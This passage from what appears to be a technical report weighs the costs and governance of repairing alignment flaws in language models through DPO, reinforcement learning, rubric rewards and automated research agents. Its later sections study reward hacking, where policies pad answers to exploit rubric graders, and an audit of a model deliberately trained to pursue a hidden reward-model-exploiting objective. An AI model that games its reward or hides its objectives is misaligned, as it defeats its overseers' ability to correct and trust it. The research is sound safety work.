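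Published preference datasets are much larger than the sets of pairs researchers have used to correct single flaws. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Tulu 3, a set of open models from AllenAI, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs and that Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. Meta gathered its data in 14 stages, an early example of routinely collecting new preferences.

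A larger dataset isn't always better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Training and testing

Reinforcement learning usually costs several times as much as DPO at the same model size. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO processes existing responses, so it can handle all the tokens of a response in parallel, while reinforcement learning has to generate new responses one token at a time before it can score them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm long associated with RLHF, also trains a second network to predict rewards. GRPO drops that network but still has to generate the responses.

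The size of the gap depends on what researchers hold constant. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared single runs of PPO and DPO, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reported training times for policies with 13 billion parameters. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained small sets of added weights for three passes through the data, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning method. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measured the compute needed to reach a 65% win rate.

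| Source | Reinforcement learning | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 56 node-hours | 4 node-hours | 14 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 72 hours | 9 hours | 8, if both used equally many chips |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 160–320 GPU-hours | 33 GPU-hours | 5–10 |
| *TUR-DPO* | 67 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours | 1.4 |

A team that uses RLHF saves little by not retraining the reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), training an English reward model took 192 GPU-hours and training a policy against it took 7,200, so the reward model added less than 3%. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it added about 14% to the training time. The exception is a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement instead of only producing a score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, training one on the same English data took more than 16,000 GPU-hours.

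Applying the reward can take even less time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained reasoning models with rewards that a program could check. Computing those rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 training steps, while generating responses took 81% to 87% of the time in the later, more expensive stage. A learned reward model would take longer to score responses, but changing its scores would not speed up generation.

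The gap can be very large for reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a sweep of DPO learning rates for a 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per job. The first set of final reinforcement learning runs took about five days. The team later continued its best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Most of that training was meant to improve the model, so a team correcting a verbal tic might need far less.

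Testing takes a substantial share of a repair's compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ran many DPO experiments and used about 29% of its compute for evaluation. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took more compute to test than to train. Reasoning models also take a lot of compute to test because they write long answers.

### A budget for one flaw

Suppose a team wants to correct padding in a chatbot with about 8 billion parameters. It could edit the reward model's scores and reoptimise, add 1,000 targeted synthetic pairs, or collect 20,000 human pairs. The budget below uses these assumptions:

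- Reinforcement learning takes 28 hours on two nodes and DPO takes 4 hours on one, as in *Tulu 3*. Each node has eight GPUs. (*Less is More* (2025) reports a similar 36 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.)
- A GPU costs \$2 an hour. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) used a rate of \$1.29 for an A100, and newer GPUs tend to cost more.
- Retraining the reward model on the old and new pairs costs as much as a DPO run.
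- A synthetic pair costs \$0.10, half for writing the responses and half for the label. A human pair costs \$0.50, the figure in the sample budget of *Skywork-Reward-V2*.
- Tests take 13 GPU-hours for any repaired policy, which is 29% of the combined cost of a DPO run and its tests.
- Every repair works at the first attempt, and diagnosis costs the same for all of them.

| Repair | Judgements | Reward model | Policy | Tests | Total |
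|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score edit, then reinforcement learning | \$0 | \$0 | \$896 | \$26 | \$922 |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs, DPO | \$100 | \$0 | \$64 | \$26 | \$190 |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs, reward model and reinforcement learning | \$100 | \$64 | \$896 | \$26 | \$1,086 |
| 20,000 human pairs, DPO | \$10,000 | \$0 | \$64 | \$26 | \$10,090 |
| 20,000 human pairs, reward model and reinforcement learning | \$10,000 | \$64 | \$896 | \$26 | \$10,986 |

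The score edit needs no labels, but it costs almost five times as much as synthetic pairs with DPO because it uses reinforcement learning, which is much more expensive. With the same training method, the score edit is cheaper than synthetic pairs. The team could use the edited reward model to score fresh responses, then train on the best and worst with DPO, as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* did. *Less is More* generated and scored five responses to each of 20,000 prompts in about 14 GPU-hours. At \$2 an hour, that adds \$28 and brings the total for this version to \$118.

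Collecting human pairs and training on them with DPO can also be cheaper than a score edit followed by reinforcement learning. At \$0.50 a pair, it is cheaper below about 1,660 pairs. With all 20,000 pairs, it is cheaper if the reinforcement learning run needs more than about 5,400 GPU-hours, assuming DPO still costs a fourteenth as much. The English run in *HelpSteer3-Preference* needed more than that. At \$1 a pair, the threshold doubles to about 10,800 GPU-hours.

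Repeated attempts have the same effect. If the team has to train and test the policy 13 times to find the right strength for a score edit, reinforcement learning costs \$11,986. Thirteen DPO runs on one set of human pairs cost \$11,170, including the labels. Thirteen attempts is a reasonable number, since Lambert estimates that developing a full training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, although repairing one flaw should take less.

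Collecting new human preference pairs is always the slowest option. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, collecting 20,000 takes seven to ten weeks, while editing the score and running reinforcement learning takes a little over a day. The new pairs also don't guarantee a better repair, because 20,000 neutral comparisons would hardly dilute a bias in 100,000 old pairs.

Staff time may matter more than the smaller expenses. Chen and colleagues paid researchers \$150 an hour, so one person's 40-hour week of diagnosis would cost \$6,000. That is more than six times the cost of the score edit with reinforcement learning, but a team that skips the diagnosis could correct the wrong flaw.

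### Several policies or several flaws

Developers can train several policies with one reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the same reward model to train a Llama policy and a Qwen policy. On four chat benchmarks, the Llama policy's average score rose from 33.2 to 40.9 and the Qwen policy's rose from 40.0 to 52.3. Developers can edit a shared reward model once for all its policies, but they still have to train and test each policy separately. For five policies, the score edit with reinforcement learning costs \$4,610.

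Preference pairs can be used for several policies too. If the same 20,000 human pairs work for all five policies, DPO costs \$10,450, most of it for labels. A shared reward model saves money when pairs made from one policy's responses don't correct another policy well. DPO with separate human pairs for each of the five policies would cost \$50,450, while collecting one set, retraining a shared reward model and running reinforcement learning five times would cost \$14,674. Under these assumptions, the shared reward model is cheaper even with two policies, provided its scores are reliable on both.

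Repairing several flaws together saves on training but not necessarily on labeling. Making five score edits before a single reinforcement learning run costs \$922, compared with \$4,610 for five separate repairs. If each flaw needs its own 20,000 human pairs, combining the DPO runs only lowers the total from \$50,450 to \$50,090. Having raters judge pairs that cover several flaws could save more, but then you couldn't tell from a single label which flaw decided the choice.

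If the policy gets worse after a combined repair, the team has to work out which edit was responsible. It could train five more policies, leaving out a different edit each time, but with reinforcement learning that would cost another \$4,610 and cancel the saving. These checks are much cheaper with DPO.

### Automated repair

AI agents can now do part of the diagnosis and most of the trial and error. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces individual failures, such as sycophancy, with little human work. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

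For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. The rules barred the agents from training the model on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model.

The agents tended to settle on one kind of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, they combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the activation direction associated with refusal.

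One DPO method creates preference pairs without raters. The model answers a question and then receives a templated challenge to its answer. The same model writes two replies under different system prompts, one that keeps to the answer and one that gives in. The method labels the reply that keeps to the answer as the preferred one.

The best methods improved results on all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents never saw. On the seven failures where human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. At about \$4 an hour per agent, five agents cost \$128 over that time, excluding GPUs and monitoring. A researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, at a cost of up to \$1,200. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored, so it probably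 scored well partly by luck.

The repairs may have reduced capabilities, but the tests were too small to establish this. Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. In the full results, however, scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but the test used only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of about 11 points. It is hard to dismiss ten drops out of ten as noise, even though some of the repairs shared a starting model. Detecting a drop a quarter as large would take about 16 times as many prompts, so cheaper repairs may require more spending on tests.

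Chen and colleagues also tried a joint repair on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training sets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, rejecting any that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. The best set had about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Tulu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used far more data, but their datasets also covered general preferences, and the early Opus model had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If it didn't, the team would have to repeat the repair.

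Automation favours repairs with short training runs. In 48 hours, an agent has time for up to 96 half-hour runs but only one complete 28-hour run of reinforcement learning. The agent could also try hundreds of score edits on stored responses, but Lamparth and colleagues' proof means the agent would still have to train policies to check for side effects.

Agents also need benchmarks to test their methods on. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. For a flaw without benchmarks, people would first have to write and judge several sets of test cases. The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 examples each, so three to five of them might need 600 to 1,000 human judgements, far fewer than the 20,000 in the budget.

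## Whether a separate objective is easier to govern

A team can repair a learned objective with little effort and still be unable to tell its managers, its customers or a regulator what it changed. Governing a training target means keeping control of it through many such repairs, often when different people choose, make and check each one. Four tests cover most of this: whether people can see what the target rewards, change one part of it, predict how the change will affect the policy, and verify that the trained policy changed as predicted.

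A separate reward model gives developers something to inspect, which seems to make governance easier, but an ordinary one is opaque. A large network produces its single score, and nobody can read the reasons for that score from the network's parameters. Developers can instead build a reward from named parts, such as one score for accuracy and another for flattery, each with its own weight. A team that uses a direct method has no separate reward model, so it has to govern its preference dataset.

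| Test | Opaque reward model | Reward built from named parts | Preference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it rewards | Only by scoring test responses | Yes, if each score measures what its name suggests | People can read the pairs, but the labels don't record reasons |
| Change one part | Roughly, by subtracting or projecting out a feature | Yes, by changing a weight | Roughly, because each pair differs in several features |
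| Predict the effect | The intended effect often, side effects poorly | The intended effect in mild tests, less well under strong optimisation | Well for common patterns, poorly for rare ones |
| Verify that the policy followed | By testing the policy | By testing the policy | By testing the policy |

The last row is the same in every column because the policy is separate from the reward it is trained on. Even someone who could read the reward perfectly couldn't tell from it what the policy had learned.

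### Testing an opaque reward model from outside

An opaque reward model will score any response, so people can investigate it by experiment. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether realistic disturbances, such as typos in the prompt or a different format in the response, make a reward model less sure of choices it should get right. For each labelled pair they compute the model's confidence in the winner, $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, before and after the disturbance. If $\Delta$ is the fall in confidence on a pair, the size of the effect is

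$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}$$

If confidence falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is 0.2. With 400 pairs, the average fall is four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model fails the audit only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses. There is no default margin, so the user has to decide how much unreliability is acceptable.

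The audit covers ten kinds of disturbance. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, a flawless reward model would fail at least one of them 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues correct for the number of tests.

This kind of audit needs only scores, which a DPO-trained policy also provides through its implicit reward. Zang and colleagues list DPO-trained models as one of the main families of reward model. An opaque reward model therefore has little advantage over a direct method on the first test. In both cases, the auditor finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

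Changing one part of a reward model is also difficult. Projecting a feature out of its activations can remove useful information along with the bias, as Fein and colleagues found with sycophancy.

### Adding named rules to a reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made part of a reward readable. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human labels had been a clumsy way to teach this. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a mistake often meant relabelling old data or collecting more.

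Their method breaks the desired behaviour into short statements that are true or false of a response, for example that it contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user. A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each statement is true. With $\phi_i$ for these estimates, plus a few summary scores computed from them, the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

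where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is an ordinary reward model and the $w_i$ are weights.

The developers write rules that rank a polite refusal of a dangerous request above a judgmental one, and both above dangerous help. A language model writes examples of each kind, and a simple procedure fits weights, aiming to score the better response in each pair at least 1 point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of request. The developers can then check the rankings on held-out examples and catch some mistakes before they train a policy.

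Mu and colleagues compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. Members of the team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

| Reward used in training | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
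| Helpfulness preferences and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The policy trained with the rules was slightly less safe and avoided most of those refusals. Better human data might have narrowed the gap. In a first run with the human labels, the policy refused every acceptable request in the test set. The researchers traced this to a shortage of low-rated refusals among the comparisons and had to repair the data before going on. Missing examples are hard to notice by reading pairs, and the researchers found the shortage only after they had trained a policy.

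The rules could also repair an existing reward model. One had learned from outdated safety labels and made its policy refuse too much. Adding the rules made the policy safer and reduced needless refusals by 10%. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* confirms that the company has used the method, and The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has included it in its safety training since GPT-4.

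Only the safety part of this reward is readable, though. When the researchers switched off the ordinary reward model on safety prompts and kept the rules, refusals of acceptable requests rose slightly, so the opaque reward model had been contributing something that no rule described. The rules are also of little use if the grader can't recognise what they describe, such as judgmental language. On statements the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%.

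### Turning a constitution into weighted criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to write a whole reward in named parts. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model can score one at a time.

Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so those became two criteria. An early criterion for political balance was also split, into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning ones, so that an answer that argues both sides can be rewarded differently from one that argues neither. The finished rubric had 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many describe situations that seldom came up in the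 experiments, so the researchers used only 89, choosing those whose scores varied enough to be informative and any they planned to adjust.

The criterion for sycophancy had to be revised because it looked for praise, which can be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's stated opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer, and scores how far the original answer had moved from it towards what the user wanted to hear. Each score therefore requires generating another answer.

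The weights came from AI feedback. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on the criteria and then ranked the same responses with the full constitution in front of them. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

and the researchers chose the weights $\beta_i$ that made the rankings most probable, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. For each model they had about 800 rankings.

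The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward favoured sycophantic answers even though the constitution Gemma was applying explicitly discourages them. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An opaque reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference, and nobody would have found it without testing for it.

A single weight can mislead when criteria overlap. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of +0.3 and unwarranted praise a weight of −0.5. If the two scores usually rise together by one level, the reward falls by 0.2, so it discourages sycophancy despite the positive weight. With 89 criteria and about 800 rankings, some weights will also be noisy. A weight with an unexpected sign is a good reason to investigate, but a team should confirm the problem by comparing the total reward of sycophantic and frank answers.

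To correct the reward, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma_r\,\big(g_{\text{syc}}(x,y) + g_{\text{contr}}(x,y)\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{syc}}$ measures bending towards the user's opinion, $g_{\text{contr}}$ measures bending away from it to seem independent, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the original reward. At $\beta=1$, raising either score by one level lowers the reward by $\sigma_r$. It makes sense to penalise both, because contradicting users on principle is no more honest than flattering them.

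Gaebler and colleagues then trained policies and measured how much a policy's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. A stronger penalty reduced the difference substantially for all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments, which were not in the training set. Some difference remained even at the strongest setting. The researchers attribute this partly to grading errors, since the penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader gives that answer too low a sycophancy score.

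They also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours couldn't receive negative weights or undesirable ones positive weights, and it gave similar results. Such a constraint prevents errors like Gemma's without anyone having to spot them.

### Adjusting political lean and helpfulness

Political lean is a useful test because it has no agreed right answer. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, then reversed the change. They trained policies on questions from 18 US political topics, such as immigration and healthcare, and tested them on those topics and seven others, including abortion and guns. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which side would like each answer better.

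All three models moved in the expected direction, including on the new topics. The policies covered about as wide a political range as a collection of existing open and commercial models, and those based on Gemma and Qwen matched or exceeded both ends of that collection's range.

The second experiment raised the reward for helpfulness on harmful requests. The policies became both more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of request left out of training. This was almost unavoidable, because the more helpful answer to each chosen prompt was also the less safe one. Changing the reward weights lets a developer choose how much safety to give up for helpfulness, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

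The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weight hardly affected harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weight mostly preserved the order of the policies from liberal to conservative, but it made some of them more liberal, particularly Gemma policies with a strong conservative weight. Gaebler and colleagues consider some interaction natural because judgements about harm have political content. A team could not have predicted this interaction from the weights, so it would still need to test each combination it planned to use.

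General abilities stayed roughly stable across the settings. Some trained policies scored below the original models on IFEval, but the test had only 200 prompts.

### Keeping biased labels out of a reward

Named parts also limit what a reward can learn. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs for a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and the other in an occupation where at most 10% are. They changed only the person's name and pronouns. Then they corrupted the preference labels by switching each one that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100%.

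Ordinary reward models learned the bias from the corrupted labels and passed it on to the policies trained on their choices. These policies also gave more stereotyped film recommendations, although the corrupted labels were only about jobs. The rubric rewards passed on very little of the bias, even when every label followed the stereotype.

The rubric has a criterion for whether a person's gender changed the answer, but none for which gender benefits. A weight on that criterion can discourage unequal treatment in general, but it can't favour sending women towards nursing and men towards engineering. That bias could only come from another criterion that happened to correlate with it.

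The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the ordinary reward models trained only on 400 job pairs, while the rubric reward used 200 job pairs along with uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments. But the explanation doesn't depend on those numbers. It also implies that a rubric that can't represent a prejudice will leave out any reasonable preference its writers overlooked, and that preference will have no effect on the reward even if raters hold it.

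### What the steering experiments leave open

In all these experiments, the researchers prepared a fixed set of candidate responses for each prompt. For a harmful request there were usually four, ranging from refusal to full compliance. The policy learned to imitate the candidate with the highest reward. Unlike in reinforcement learning, it didn't search for its own high-scoring responses, so it had no chance to find ones that exploit flaws in the grader. Imitating conservative answers unsurprisingly made the model more conservative. The stronger findings are that the changes carried over to new topics and left most other measurements unchanged.

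Gaebler and colleagues adjusted only a few of the 89 criteria and trained one policy per setting. They also warn that the rubric gives no direct control over behaviours it omits, and that training pressure may shift towards those behaviours.

The reward in this set-up only chose training examples, which amounts to editing a dataset. A team that uses a direct method such as DPO could label its preference pairs with the same scores. On this evidence, the benefit comes from naming the parts of the objective, which a team can do without reinforcement learning.

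Naming the parts takes a lot of grading. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million scores. The researchers could reuse the scores for every new set of weights, so changing priorities later required only new training and tests.

### How policies exploit a readable rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) let policies search for high scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies checked the results with the same rubrics.

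Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the newly credited criteria, by weight, were grading errors. With the stronger grader, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

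The most common error involved criteria with two requirements. If a criterion requires a drug's dose and its main side effect, the grader may credit an answer that gives only the dose. Graders also credited claims that the answer implied but didn't state, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were almost the same, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

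A policy can also exploit a rubric that the grader applies correctly. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

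Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics caused the problem. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can satisfy many criteria of the first kind by writing more, and the responses did become much longer and contain more false claims. This is the same padding flaw, even though each criterion looks reasonable. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained only one policy per setting. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties but did not test either.

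The result is mixed evidence on whether a separate objective is easier to govern. The researchers could diagnose the problem by adding up the weights for each type of criterion, which nobody can do with an opaque reward model. But people had been able to read these rubrics all along, and reading them had not prevented the problem.

Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't optimise against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader so they can see when a policy starts to exploit one. They have also tried using an AI agent to detect that moment from training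 logs.

### Checking whether the policy followed

A named reward does allow one kind of check that an opaque one doesn't. Since people can write the rubric down, they can put it in the policy's prompt and see whether it still makes a difference. Mahmoud and colleagues sample responses $y$ from the policy with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, then compare how probable those responses are with and without it:

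$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi(y|x,C)\Big]$$

The average is normally negative because the responses came from the policy that had the rubric. The closer it gets to zero, the more the policy behaves as though it always had the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the checkers' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, it peaked within 100 steps of the checkers' peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A team could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without paying for three expensive checkers.

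$\Delta$ measures only whether the policy follows the rubric. In the strongly graded medical run, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, but the checkers judged the final policy worse overall than the original model. A team therefore also needs some tests that don't come from the rubric.

### Governing the dataset instead

Most of this evidence can also be used to argue against a separate objective. An ordinary reward model is opaque, so separating it from the policy gives a team two opaque networks instead of one. The named parts of an objective interact, as helpfulness and political lean did. The policy also may not follow the stated target. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to prompts for one personality, but the goblin habit spread to others.

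They can add that a team can govern a dataset well. The team can number each version, record who labelled each pair and under what instructions, and require someone to approve every change. An outside auditor can read the pairs without knowing anything about neural networks, and can rerun the training from the same files to check whether it produces the same behaviour.

This reply is strong on record-keeping but weaker on the tests of seeing and changing. Many flaws don't appear in any single pair. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time, every label may look defensible, and a reviewer would have to count about 400 such pairs before the excess reached two standard errors. Rare patterns are even harder to spot. Bhalla and colleagues found some so rare that a reviewer reading 1,000 random pairs would expect to see only one example.

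Each preference pair also compares several features at once. A team that reverses a label to discourage bullet points also reverses any signal the label gave about accuracy or tone. With a named reward, the team can lower the weight on bullet points and leave the other features unchanged, provided the grader can distinguish between them.

A team that uses a reward model still has to govern its data, because most reward models learn from preference pairs. Even named rewards can depend partly on preference data. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights to rankings, and Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on human preferences. A team with a separate objective usually has to keep records of both the objective and the data.

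The strongest case for dividing a reward into named parts is that a manager can understand and take responsibility for a change such as doubling the penalty for flattery, which nobody could do in the same sense for 100,000 preference labels. The manager would still need to see tests of the resulting model, because the effect of doubling a penalty depends on the grader and on the weights of all the other parts.

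### What the law requires and what developers publish

In the European Union, documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must maintain technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers who sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to keep this documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build the model into their own systems, according to the Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025).

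Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation to include, where applicable, what the model is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. The documentation must also cover the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider filtered it. The requirement to document the objective applies both to providers that use reward models and to those that use DPO.

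The wording concerns what the provider designed the model to optimise, which can differ from what the model learned. A provider whose reward model gives higher scores to padded answers could truthfully write that it designed its chatbot to give answers people prefer. A fuller answer would list the reward signals and their weights, or describe the preference data and the tests for known biases. Such an answer is easiest for a provider whose reward has named parts. The public usually won't see the answer, because the duty is to give authorities the documentation on request.

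The documents developers publish voluntarily tend to describe intentions. Gaebler and colleagues chose Claude's constitution partly because few developers have published a broad account of how their models should behave. OpenAI has done so in its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, as the company pointed out after the GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The Model Spec gave outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, but they couldn't tell from it that the rewards had moved away from that standard.

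The same account omits the weights OpenAI gave its reward signals. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Users would then learn about changes in behaviour, though not necessarily about changes in the reward.

OpenAI has been more open about its research. Mu and colleagues released the code for fitting their weights and the full prompts for their grader, so anyone can read what their rules rewarded. But the rules implement a simplified example policy and don't show what OpenAI rewards in ChatGPT.

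### Looking for an objective that nobody disclosed

If a developer's description of the target is incomplete or wrong, auditors have to infer the target by studying the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can do this. They trained a language model on documents describing invented quirks of reward models, then trained it to exploit those quirks even when users would not want the result. One quirk was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The model learned to exploit quirks in general, including some that the second stage of training had not covered.

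Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data identified the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not identify the objective.

One team's failure is weak evidence about which kind of access matters, and the exercise did not compare access to a reward model with access to preference data. But the three successful teams could search more than the model's answers, and for some of them the training data supplied important clues. This supports keeping good records of the data, whichever training method a developer uses. A regulator who receives only a written description of the training target is in a position closer to the unsuccessful team's than to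 that of the other three.
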